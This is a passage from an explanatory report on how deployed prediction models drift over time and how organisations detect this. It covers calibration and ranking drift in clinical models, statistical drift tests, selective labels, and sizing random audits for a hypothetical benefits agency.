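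Researchers usually measure ranking with the area under the curve (AUC), also called the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC of the VA score was stable throughout the study, but for the veterans with the highest predicted risks, the predictions no longer matched actual outcomes.

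An earlier VA study found the same pattern over a longer period. Davis and colleagues (2017) compared seven models that predict which hospital patients will develop acute kidney injury. They trained the models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on admissions from the next nine years. According to *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, the c-statistics stayed at roughly 0.75, while all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. The share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, so a model that kept forecasting the original rate would have overestimated the number of cases by about a quarter.

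The type of model affected the size of the error. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison for deaths within 30 days in *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, using seven methods trained on 2006 admissions. Davis's thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, covers both outcomes. For every method, calibration deteriorated and discrimination held up, but random forests, which average many decision trees, and neural networks drifted less than regressions. An agency might therefore slow the decline by choosing a different type of model, although these results come from only two predictions in one hospital system.

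Calibration can drift much further than it did in the kidney models. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. At the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%. The average prediction went from about a third too high to nearly three times the actual rate. By then, anyone using the score as a benchmark would have concluded that a hospital with average results was preventing 63% of expected deaths.

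Whether such an error matters depends on how people use the prediction. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) examined models for acute kidney injury, sepsis and delirium in different hospitals. AUC showed no significant change over the years. Calibration shifted in some of the sepsis and delirium models, but this did not affect their clinical usefulness as measured by decision curve analysis. That method calculates a net benefit:

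net benefit = true flags / all cases − (false flags / all cases) × t / (1 − t)

Here t is the risk at which someone decides to act. Suppose the benefits agency flags claims with at least a 20% risk of error, which implies it is willing to check four sound claims to find one faulty one. A false flag then counts a quarter as much as a true one. With 800 true flags and 900 false ones among 10,000 claims, the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.09 × 0.25, or 0.0575, equivalent to finding 575 faulty claims with no false flags. If predictions drift but few claims cross the cut-off, the net benefit hardly changes, though a budget forecast based on the same predictions could be badly wrong.

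Rankings can also deteriorate, sometimes suddenly. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) cites a study of MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records, in which a 2008 change of electronic record system coincided with sudden falls in the AUC of models that predict death. An AUC that has been stable for several years may therefore still fall when the software changes.

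### What the 91% figure measured

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) reported in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* that performance degraded over time in 91% of the cases they tested. They paired four kinds of model with 32 datasets, making 128 pairs. For each pair, they chose a random date, trained the model on the preceding year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates and intervals. None of the models was deployed or updated after training.

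The measure was relative error:

relative error = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at the time of training

A relative error of 1 means no change. A relative error of 2 means the squared error has doubled, which makes the typical error about 41% larger. A waiting-time forecast that used to be off by 10 minutes would then be off by about 14. This is not the same as a loss of accuracy in percentage points. The paper gives no numerical cut-off for what counted as degradation in the 91%, so pairs with a small rise in error and pairs with an explosive one could both have counted. In a separate analysis, the paper treats a model as accurate while its relative error stays below 2, but it does not apply that standard to the 128 pairs.

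The 128 cases also came from only 32 datasets, many of them related. Fifteen contained flight delays at US airports, 11 contained stock prices, four came from outpatient facilities of one hospital and two recorded the weather in Basel. Airports share storms and airlines, and stocks share market movements, so the datasets were far from independent. Stock prices are also a problem for random forests, which average values from their training data and so cannot predict a price higher than any in that data. Some of the failures may therefore reflect a poor match between model and task.

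The formula for average loss shows that an unchanged model can get worse, apart from chance, only if the joint distribution of the inputs and the quantity being predicted changes. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that AI "aging" is separate from drift on the grounds that models got worse on data without abrupt changes. They excluded datasets with sudden jumps in the quantity being predicted, but the relationship between the inputs and that quantity can change without such a jump. Their results do show that a model can fail on data that look steady to the people in charge of it.

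In the same study, errors for some models of patient traffic and weather remained almost unchanged for several years. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while a linear regression trained on the same data stayed accurate. A model's age is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy, even among models trained on identical data.

### Changes in language models

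Studies of language models cover shorter periods, partly because providers replace the models often. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that a later version of OpenAI's GPT-4 did much worse on some tasks than one from a few months before. Critics objected that the researchers had mistaken changed behavior for lost ability.

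A model's score can fall sharply after an update even if the model has lost no ability. Suppose a test consists of 100 claims that all contain an error, and a model that cannot tell faulty claims from sound ones answers "error" every time. It scores 100%. After an update, it answers "no error" every time and scores 0%. On a test with 50 faulty claims and 50 sound ones, both versions would score 50%, because the update changed only the model's default answer. The change could still cause serious trouble for an agency that relied on the old answers, so a test of the whole system should count it as a failure even if a test of the model's ability does not.

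A model's answers can also vary when its overall score looks fairly steady. *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* tested three models on the same fracture cases one month apart. ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 77.8%, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 77.7% to 73.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 46.3% to 54.9%, but its F1-score, which combines precision and sensitivity, fell from 60.2% to 47.1%, probably because it was missing more fractures while raising fewer false alarms.

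None of the three changes was statistically significant, because answers changed in both directions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 13 correct answers became wrong and 19 wrong ones became correct, a net gain of six from 32 changes. The sample was small enough that a net loss of four correct answers lowered ChatGPT-5.2's accuracy by 5.2 points. A repeat test of this kind also cannot distinguish the effect of a provider's update from the model's ordinary variation in answering the same question.

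### Whether a general rate of decline exists

The published studies do not support a general figure such as "2% a year", because their results cannot be converted to a common unit. They include a loss of 16.5 points in sensitivity, a doubling of squared error and a prediction nearly three times too high. Even within one study, performance can decline by one measure and not by another, as with the VA score.

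The timing also differs. EuroSCORE's overestimates grew over a decade, while Penn's model changed within months and then partly recovered. After the initial drop, the share of appointments it flagged rose by about 0.8 percentage points a month between June and December 2020, probably because patients resumed routine care. A comparison between 2019 and 2022 might have shown little change and missed the episode.

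The same event can push two systems in opposite directions. During the pandemic, Penn's model flagged about a fifth fewer appointments. Alerts from a sepsis model in other US hospitals rose by 43%, according to a 2021 study that Parikh and colleagues cite. Hospitals had canceled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

Several systems continued to perform well for years, including the Scottish emergency-admission model when it received fresh records. The VA score did not drift significantly between 2016 and 2018, although the VA had not yet deployed it. Penn's model also did well before the pandemic. Its developers, quoted in Physician's Weekly, reported good performance in a group of patients three years later, but said the model overestimated risk for patients whose predicted risk was above 10%, the group it flags.

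The studies may also be unrepresentative, because they are possible only where someone has collected outcomes for years. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Organizations that monitor carefully may also maintain their systems better, which would make the published record too optimistic. Researchers may also be more likely to write up a striking decline than three uneventful years, which would make the record too pessimistic, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

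Evidence on models that predict clinical risk shows that their ranking of patients often stays accurate for several years, while their predicted probabilities tend to become inaccurate sooner. A sudden change in care or record-keeping can reduce accuracy more in a few months than the previous few years did. It is uncertain how well these findings apply to models used for benefits or tax, where people have reasons to learn which answers avoid a flag.

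Even an accurate average rate of decline can mislead an agency about when to check a system. The VA score lost 4 points of precision over four years, an average of one point a year. But it had lost none by the end of 2018, when staff planning for that rate would have expected a 2-point loss, and it then lost 2.7 points in the following year.

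## Detecting change before outcomes are known

An organization often has to judge whether a system still works before it knows the right answers to recent cases. Several methods can detect a change in the caseload within days by comparing the system's current inputs or outputs with earlier ones. They are much less reliable for detecting whether decisions have become worse, because they flag some harmless changes and miss some serious failures.

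### Why outcome labels arrive late or never

Some outcomes take a long time to occur. Banks usually consider a borrower to have defaulted after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank that takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default risk of 5%. The bank has to wait a year to see whether about five default, and in the meantime it uses the same model on new applicants.

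Other outcomes can be determined, but doing so costs money. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) note in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* that hospitals may be unable to afford regular labeling by experts. A program can extract diagnoses from doctors' notes more cheaply, but drift can affect the program too. For example, doctors tend to write more negatively about obese patients, so the program's labels could become less accurate if a hospital treated more of them.

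Some cases never receive a label. The fictional benefits agency does not review the 8,300 claims that its model leaves unflagged each month, and a lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) shows how much late labels can delay detection. The simulated model handled 300 cases a day, and its precision declined over about five weeks. An alert was set to trigger when precision had dropped by more than five percentage points. With immediate labels, the first alert came after about ten days. Labels that arrived a week late delayed it by a week, and with labels a month late, no alert came before the simulation ended.

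### The population stability index

Banks deal with the delay by checking whether current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built the model. Their most common measure is the population stability index. An analyst divides an input into bands and compares each band's share of cases at the baseline, p, with its current share, q:

population stability index = the sum, over all bands, of (q − p) × ln(q/p)

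Here ln is the natural logarithm. No band can contribute a negative amount, so an increase in one band can't cancel a decrease in another. Suppose the incomes of the agency's claimants change as follows:

| Income band | Baseline share (p) | Current share (q) | (q − p) × ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Middle | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

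By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The agency would therefore get no alert, even though the top band has grown by half and now contains 1,000 more claims a month.

The rule of thumb is also the same however many cases and bands there are. With three bands and 100 claims, chance alone would produce an index of 0.06 or more about once in 20 samples, but with 10,000 claims it would almost never do so. If the agency used ten equal bands and 100 claims, the index would pass 0.1 by chance about a third of the time.

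Other measures lead to a different conclusion from the same figures. One compares the largest relative change in any band, here 50%, with a limit that the bank sets according to how costly a bad model would be. It is too sensitive to changes in small bands, since a rise from 1% to 1.5% is also a 50% change. Du Pisanie and colleagues propose a weighted average of standardized changes, with an alert above 0.1. For the agency's incomes, this average is 0.15, which would trigger an alert.

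The index covers one input at a time, so it misses new combinations of familiar values, such as more high earners among the self-employed. It becomes infinite if a band is empty in one period and occupied in the other, as happens when a form gains a new answer. It also doesn't show why an input changed. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for marketing. Everyone then has one more credit enquiry on record, and a model that counts enquiries may score them as riskier, although nobody has become less able to repay.

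An analyst can also apply the index to the model's scores. Checking only the average score is more likely to miss a change, because one input may shift towards higher risk while another shifts towards lower risk, leaving the average the same.

### Tests that compare old and new cases

A two-sample test calculates how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if the old and new cases came from the same distribution. This probability is called the p-value, and a p-value below a chosen level, such as 1%, triggers an alert.

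The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this for a single numerical input. For every value, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. For the agency's incomes, the largest gap is 10 percentage points, because 50% of claimants used to be in the lowest band and 40% are now. With 10,000 claims in each period, a gap of about 2.3 points is significant at the 1% level, so this test would raise an alert where the stability index did not.

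In large samples, the test also reacts to trivial changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues calculate that if the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, the p-value is 0.15%. Few bankers would rebuild a model because of such a small change, and the paper suggests that this is why banks rarely use such tests.

For images or large numbers of inputs, researchers often use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar cases are within each period with how similar they are across the two periods. A program then shuffles the cases between the periods many times. The p-value is the proportion of shuffles in which the two sets differ at least as much as the real ones did. This test can detect new combinations of values, but it needs more cases as the number of inputs grows, and a low p-value does not show what changed.

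Another method is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. The team mixes equal numbers from both periods, trains the classifier on some of them and tests it on the rest. If it is right only half the time, it has found no difference. With only the agency's income bands, the best possible classifier would be right 55% of the time, by guessing "old" for low incomes and "new" for high ones. A more successful classifier can also help the team identify which inputs changed most. The team first has to remove inputs such as claim numbers, which rise over time and could let the classifier tell the periods apart even if nothing relevant had changed.

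All these tests also work on the model's outputs. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods, including a classifier, on artificial changes to hospital data and found that applying MMD to a model's outputs worked best. Outputs are simpler than the full patient record and less likely to change when an unimportant input does.

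### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A well-calibrated model's predicted probabilities can be used to estimate its accuracy. If the agency's 1,700 flagged claims have an average predicted probability of 47%, about 800 of them should contain an error. If the probabilities of the 8,300 unflagged claims add up to 200, the model should be missing about 200 errors, so its estimated sensitivity is 80% (800 of 1,000 errors). The agency could not get this estimate from caseworkers' reviews of flagged claims.

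The estimate is only as accurate as the model's calibration, which often deteriorates before its ranking does. If every flagged claim has a 47% predicted probability of error and the agency's error rate then falls from 10% to 5% through label shift, the estimated precision stays at 47% while the true precision drops to 30%.

The number of flags can provide an estimate of the error rate. The agency's model flags 80% of faulty claims and 10% of sound ones, so

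estimated error rate = (share of claims flagged − 0.1) / 0.7

If flags fall from 1,700 to 1,350, the estimate is (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7, or 5%. This is the simplest case of black box shift estimation, which Dolin and colleagues suggest for judging the size of a label shift from unlabeled data. The method assumes that sensitivity and specificity have not changed, so the estimate could be wrong if flags fell because many self-employed claimants had left.

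The agency could also train a second model on the same old data and count how often the two models disagree. Models trained on the same data tend to agree on familiar cases and disagree more often on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the two disagree on 5% of claims at launch and 30% a year later. When two yes-or-no answers differ, exactly one is wrong, so the two error rates add up to at least 30%. At least one model is therefore wrong on 15% of claims or more, compared with 11% for the agency's model at launch. The count does not show which model is worse, and it leaves out claims that both get wrong.

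In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) developed D3M, a monitor based on such disagreement. They designed it to raise few alerts when the data change but performance does not, and they derived how many cases it needs to detect harmful changes reliably. They tested it on standard benchmarks and on a large set of hospital records.

### False alarms and missed failures

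Suppose the agency tests 100 inputs for change every day at the 1% significance level. Even when nothing has changed, each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, so staff receive an average of one a day. If the tests are independent, staff receive at least one false alarm on about 63% of days.

The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of tests. At 0.01% per test, a false alarm occurs on about one day in 100, but a change typically must be about one and a half times as large to trigger an alert. Dolin and colleagues recommend less strict procedures that limit the expected share of alarms that are false and remain valid however long testing continues.

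A team can also run fewer tests by tracking a summary figure on a control chart, a method from factory quality control that raises an alert when the figure leaves a band around its usual value. With the conventional limits of three standard deviations, a chart checked daily gives a false alarm about once a year. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days of monitoring with 100 images a day. The method distinguished adults' chest X-rays from children's, and one source of X-rays from another. Those are large changes, so the result is only weak evidence about how well the method detects gradual ones. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan (2025) adapted the technique at American Express for periodic checks of very large datasets and supported it with simulations.

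A monitoring system can raise false alarms and still miss a real failure. Lafrance and colleagues built a simulation from a survey of mental health among technology workers, using a model that predicts who seeks treatment. They gradually weakened the link between mental health problems that interfere with work and seeking treatment, but did not change the distribution of all 22 inputs. The model's precision fell from 78% to 69%. A measure similar to the stability index exceeded its alert level for at least one input in 14 of the 21 steps because of sampling noise, so an engineer investigating those alerts would have looked for an input change that did not exist. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the three most influential inputs detected no change.

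*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) reports a similar check on credit data. When the experimenters changed only the records of who had defaulted, every label-free measure, including the stability index and the model's confidence, stayed exactly the same, because none of them uses those records. The monitor's alert levels also failed to reflect a change in the applicants' finances. In one period, the unaltered data had a stability index of 1.03, which already triggered the highest severity rating, so the rating stayed the same when the experimenters disturbed incomes and debts and the index rose to 1.21.

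The agency's new savings rule has the same effect as the altered default records, because it makes some claims faulty without changing what claimants write on the forms. The stability index does not change, and a classifier cannot tell old claims from new ones. The model's confidence still implies a precision of 47%, and the flag count still implies an error rate of 10%, although 15% of claims now contain an error. A second model trained on the old data would give different answers from the first no more often than before. A better test of the inputs would not help unless the agency assumed something about how the right answers had changed. But the agency knows when the law takes effect and can schedule a manual check of claims for that date.

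### Whether changed inputs predict worse performance

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. They applied MMD to a compressed version of the images together with the outputs of a model that looks for 14 conditions. The test detected the arrival of Covid-19 with some delay, while the model's AUC, averaged over the 14 conditions, barely changed.

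The model may have lost accuracy even though its average performance was stable. When the researchers altered the mix of patients from two hospital sites, average measures changed by less than 3%, but results for individual conditions varied more. The labels also came from a program that reads radiologists' reports. If the pandemic changed how radiologists wrote, errors in the labels could have hidden a loss of accuracy.

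Adding 5% more patients aged 18 to 35 was enough for the test to raise an alert, but it took 30% more patients aged 65 or over. A hospital might therefore learn of a change among its younger patients much sooner than one among its older patients. Kore and colleagues could not explain this difference in sensitivity.

Sample size mattered too. With 4,000 images in each set, the test detected a 40% increase in male patients. With 500, it detected none of the increases tested. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days, but a small one may need months, by which time some outcomes will be known anyway.

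Subasri and colleagues later found a closer link between drift and performance at seven Toronto-area hospitals. Using records of 143,049 patients and a model that predicts death in the hospital within two weeks, they detected changes linked to patients' age, admissions from nursing homes, the type of hospital and the number of certain blood tests. These changes coincided with a lower AUC, a lower area under the precision-recall curve (which summarizes precision at different levels of sensitivity), or both. For example, AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after changes in the use of two blood tests.

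Even there, the measures sometimes disagreed. When the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, AUC for younger patients rose by 0.07 while the area under the precision-recall curve fell by 0.26. Whether they detected a shift also depended on the length of the period. They found none for the pandemic as a whole, but they did find one in April 2020 when they compared successive two-week windows.

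An earlier experiment also found that drift and lower performance went together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. The researchers trained it on one kind of image, then switched abruptly to images from another manufacturer's equipment, another age group or another department. Their drift test detected the switches, and AUC fell each time.

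Much of the difference between these results is probably due to which changes the studies tested. The feeding-tube experiment replaced one kind of image with another all at once, and Subasri and colleagues chose scenarios that they thought might be harmful. Kore and colleagues used many changes in the patient mix that a reasonably general model could handle. All three studies used past records, so none shows how often an alert in daily operation would lead staff to a real problem. Naveed and colleagues list validating such indirect measures among six priorities for improving monitoring.

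An input alert is therefore most useful as a reason to collect some outcomes. Kore and colleagues suggest that a hospital without timely labels could pay for a full evaluation only when it detects drift. Drift detection can also reveal that a regular sample of labeled cases no longer matches the mix of cases the model handles. Suppose the agency's model is right about 95% of employees' claims and 80% of self-employed people's, and each month the agency checks 90 claims from employees and 10 from self-employed people. The sample's expected accuracy is 93.5%. If self-employed people come to make up half of all claimants, the model's true accuracy falls to 87.5%, but the sample will still show about 93.5% until someone changes its mix.

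### The case for formal hypothesis tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with tests that have known error rates. They report that 9% of FDA-registered AI health tools have a surveillance plan. That figure comes from a review of public approval summaries for 692 devices, which found a prospective study for surveillance after approval in 62 of them. A manufacturer may have a plan that its summary doesn't mention, and a hospital may do its own monitoring, so the figure is a better measure of what companies disclosed to the regulator than of how tools are monitored in hospitals.

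The proposal separates two questions that drift monitors often mix up. One test examines whether the data have changed, with the starting assumption, or null hypothesis, that the old and new distributions are identical. Another examines whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerable amount, τ. If M₀ is performance before deployment and M₁ is performance now, the null hypothesis is

M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

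For the agency, M might be precision and τ three percentage points. The team sets the number of cases, the acceptable false alarm rate, and τ in advance. It can then state how likely the test is to miss a decline of a given size, which is hard to do when a clinician occasionally looks at a chart and decides whether it seems normal.

Dolin and colleagues also consider alternatives. A model that retrains itself continually can adapt quickly, but it needs a steady supply of labels and is hard to audit because it keeps changing. Bayesian change-point detection estimates the probability that a change has occurred at each moment. It requires reliable prior assumptions, which hospitals rarely have, and doesn't identify which patients the change affects.

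The test for changed data is the weakest part of the proposal. In a large caseload, two periods are almost never identical, so the test will reject its null hypothesis for differences as small as half a percentage point in the share of men. The performance test avoids this problem because it includes a tolerance, but it requires outcome labels. To reduce the number needed, Dolin and colleagues suggest labeling the most informative cases, or substituting an earlier outcome, such as readmission within 30 days instead of 90. They acknowledge that substitutes can be inaccurate and can also drift.

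The order of the tests also matters. In the proposed procedure, a team tests performance after it finds a significant change in the data. The full procedure includes a test for concept drift, which compares inputs and outcomes together, so it also needs labels. If an agency ran only the input tests first to save money, it would never reach the performance test after the new savings rule, because its inputs would not have changed. It would need to check some outcomes on a fixed schedule, regardless of alerts.

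## Measuring errors from known outcomes and repairing the model

Because the fictional benefits agency reviews only flagged claims, it has to also check a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many errors its model misses.

### Selective labels

Outcome labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which cases get them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. Courts use risk scores to predict whether a defendant would miss the hearing or commit another crime if released. If a judge keeps the defendant in jail until trial, nobody can learn whether that person would have done either.

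Cases with labels often differ from the rest in ways that nobody recorded. A caseworker might review an unflagged claim because the claimant sounded evasive on the phone. The usual statistical corrections compare cases with the same recorded details, so they cannot account for how the claimant sounded. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), many methods could remove the bias if all the reasons for selection were recorded.

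Selective labels can even reverse what a model learns. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict which patients would have a narrowed artery reopened or bypassed, using an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Labels existed only for patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test of the arteries. The models' AUC was 0.74 to 0.77 among those patients but 0.38 to 0.48 among untested patients, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is inexact because untested patients had no such label, so the researchers used deaths and other major cardiac events within 30 days instead.

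In a hypothetical example, doctors test nearly everyone with an abnormal ECG but test people with a normal ECG mainly when symptoms or blood results suggest disease.

| | Ill, with a normal ECG | Ill, with an abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 250 of 1,000 (25%) |
| Tested patients | 45 of 140 (32%) | 225 of 900 (25%) |
| Untested patients | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 25 of 100 (25%) |

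A model trained on the tested patients learns to associate a normal ECG with higher risk, when the risk is actually lower. Schubert and colleagues found that models trained to recognize heart attacks that show up clearly on an ECG kept an AUC of 0.68 to 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.31.

Selective labels can also make a useful model look as if it is failing. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) considers models that predict laboratory results. If doctors use such a model to skip tests whose results are almost certain, the tests they still order are the ones whose results are harder to predict. The model's measured performance then drops because doctors are using it as intended.

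### How many claims a random audit needs

DWP, the UK benefits department, already runs a random audit of this kind to estimate fraud and error. *Background Information and Methodology Note* (2026) reports that specially trained staff reviewed 13,043 claims for the latest estimates, including 3,998 for universal credit. Those 3,998 were only 0.07% of universal credit claims, but an estimate's reliability depends far more on how many claims are reviewed than on their share of the caseload.

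Suppose the fictional agency wants to detect a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of that size. If it treats the original 80% as known, the number of erroneous claims it needs is

n = (1.645 × √(0.8 × 0.2) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3))² / (0.8 − 0.7)² ≈ 109

The values 1.645 for the 5% false alarm rate and 0.842 for the 80% chance of detection come from the normal distribution. The agency would raise an alert if the model had caught 80 or fewer of the 109 errors. Since one claim in ten contains an error, the agency would have to review about 1,090 randomly drawn claims to find 109 errors.

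More ambitious questions need larger samples:

| What the agency wants to detect | Erroneous claims | Claims to review |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from 80% to 70%, original level known | 109 | 1,090 |
| The same fall, with the original level estimated from an equal sample | 231 in each period | 2,310 in each period |
| Fall from 80% to 75%, original level known | 420 | 4,200 |
| Fall from 80% to 70% in any of four equal subgroups | 436 | 4,360 |
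| The same, with a 5% false alarm risk for all four together | 660 | 6,600 |

The last two rows assume that 10% of claims in every subgroup contain an error. They differ because four separate tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The agency can reduce the extra work by using the reviews of flagged claims that caseworkers already do. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, caseworkers find 700 errors among the month's flagged claims, and 300 remain among about 8,400 unflagged ones. If sensitivity were still 80%, finding 700 errors would mean that only 175 remained. The agency can tell 300 from 175 by reviewing about 700 unflagged claims. A random sample of 1,090 claims from the whole caseload would include about 900 unflagged ones, so this method saves about 200 reviews. For four subgroups, the extra work falls from about 3,600 reviews to 2,800, which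 the agency could spread over a year.

Stratified sampling, which draws a set number of claims from each part of the caseload, can further reduce the number of claims to review. Suppose the 2,000 unflagged claims with the highest scores contain 150 of the 200 missed errors, and the other 6,300 contain 50. Reviewing 255 claims from each part gives an estimate about as precise as reviewing 700 claims drawn at random. Each reviewed claim represents about 8 claims in the high-scoring part and about 25 in the rest. If reviewers find 19 errors in the high-scoring part and two in the rest, the estimated total is 19 × 2,000/255 + 2 × 6,300/255, or about 198. These weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the scores no longer rank claims well, although it becomes less precise.

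A small subgroup needs its own sample. If 2% of claimants belong to it, a random draw of 1,090 claims contains about 22 of their claims and only two errors. Sampling directly from the subgroup is much more efficient, but its members submit only 200 claims a month, so reaching 1,090 would take more than five months even if the agency reviewed every claim. The agency has to either wait or accept that it can detect only larger falls.

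The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has the same problem with tax returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the IRS ran about 15,000 stratified random audits a year alongside audits of returns that looked suspicious. Because critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers, the researchers used past random audits to test ways of combining the two programs. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted underpayment recovered plenty of money but gave a substantially biased estimate of underpayment in the whole population.

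Adding a few random choices greatly reduced the bias. Henderson and colleagues also designed a method that gives riskier returns a higher chance of selection and then weights the results, as in the example above. This method recovered similar amounts of money and gave an unbiased estimate, but the estimate varied more from sample to sample.

### Checking results as they arrive

The 109-error calculation is for a single test, but an agency will want to check every month. If it runs a separate test at the 5% level each month, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. If it instead tests all the accumulated data each month, the risk grows more slowly because the tests share data, but with enough repetitions a false alarm is still practically certain.

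The agency can use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart to check each result as it arrives. Suppose it reviews 250 randomly chosen claims a month and finds about 25 errors. It adds 3 points to a running total for each error that the model missed and subtracts 1 for each error that the model caught, but never lets the total fall below zero. At 80% sensitivity, ten errors typically add 6 points and subtract 8, so the total stays low. At 70%, they add 9 and subtract 7, so the total climbs.

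If the agency sets the alert at 25 points, it can expect a false alarm about once every four years. The chart detects a fall to 70% after just under four months on average, and a fall to 50% after about one month. A test that required 109 errors would take more than four months to detect either fall.

Another approach limits the risk of a false alarm over the system's whole life. The agency starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 for each missed error and multiplies it by 0.875 for each caught one. At 80% sensitivity the average score stays at 1, because 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. By a theorem of probability, the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the agency checks it. If sensitivity is 70% from the start, the score reaches 20 after about 110 errors on average.

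A confidence sequence extends this idea by running a similar test for every possible value of sensitivity and keeping the values that no test has ruled out. These values form a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true sensitivity at every moment. An ordinary confidence interval is narrower, but its 95% chance applies only to one planned moment.

The CUSUM chart is better for spotting a change at an unknown date, because a score that starts at 1 shrinks while the model works well and has to recover before it can signal a later decline. If the model ran at 80% for 200 errors and then fell to 70%, the score would typically need about 290 more errors to reach 20, while the chart would need about 93 to signal. A confidence sequence is more useful for showing whether a new version meets a fixed minimum. Dolin and colleagues treat this as a separate test from comparing the model with its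 level before deployment. A model that launched at 90% could fall to 82% and fail the comparison while still meeting a minimum of 80%.

### Late and unreliable labels

Random audits take time, and DWP's analysts receive the final data four to five months after the last interviews start. An agency that uses only the labels it has so far can be misled, because simple cases finish first. Suppose that 60 of 100 errors are simple, and the model catches 54 of them, while the other 40 involve hidden income, and the model catches 26. If reviewers can confirm only the simple errors within a month, sensitivity looks like 90% at first and later drops to 80%. A fair comparison would use results from claims of the same age, such as this month's early results and the early results from launch.

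Missing cases can also distort the result. For every 100 claims DWP reviewed, it abandoned about 18 others, more than half of them because it had recently acted on the claim or planned to. Excluding these claims is reasonable in a survey of fraud and error, but it could bias an estimate of a model's sensitivity, because the model's own flags may have prompted some of the recent action. If half of the fictional agency's flagged claims were excluded for this reason, the audit would contain 400 caught errors for every 200 missed ones, and sensitivity would appear to be 67%.

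Even a low rate of reviewer mistakes matters when errors are rare. Suppose reviewers wrongly find an error in 2% of the 8,100 sound claims the model left unflagged. This adds 162 false errors to the 200 real ones the model missed, so estimated sensitivity falls to 69%, almost exactly the decline the audit is meant to detect. A second reviewer could check every claim the first marked as faulty, about 30 in a sample of 700 unflagged claims. The agency would also need second reviews of some claims marked as sound to find errors the first reviewer overlooked.

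If reviewers defer to the model, the estimate is instead too high. Suppose they know which claims have no flag and therefore overlook half of the errors the model missed. The agency then counts 100 missed errors instead of 200, and sensitivity appears to be 89%. DWP has a safeguard against this in its model for universal credit advances, which are early payments to new claimants. According to the NAO, DWP mixes flagged requests with a control group and removes the risk scores before caseworkers see them.

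A control group also helps to estimate sensitivity, because

sensitivity = precision / overall error rate × share of cases flagged

DWP found that its model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a randomized control group. If this means that fraud was three times as common among flagged requests as among all requests, a model that flagged a tenth of requests would catch about 30% of the fraudulent ones and miss about 70%.

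The definition of a correct label can change too. DWP no longer counts missing evidence as fraud if a universal credit claimant returns and passes a check. This change alone reduced its estimate of universal credit fraud for 2024–25 by £130 million.

### Grading answers from language models

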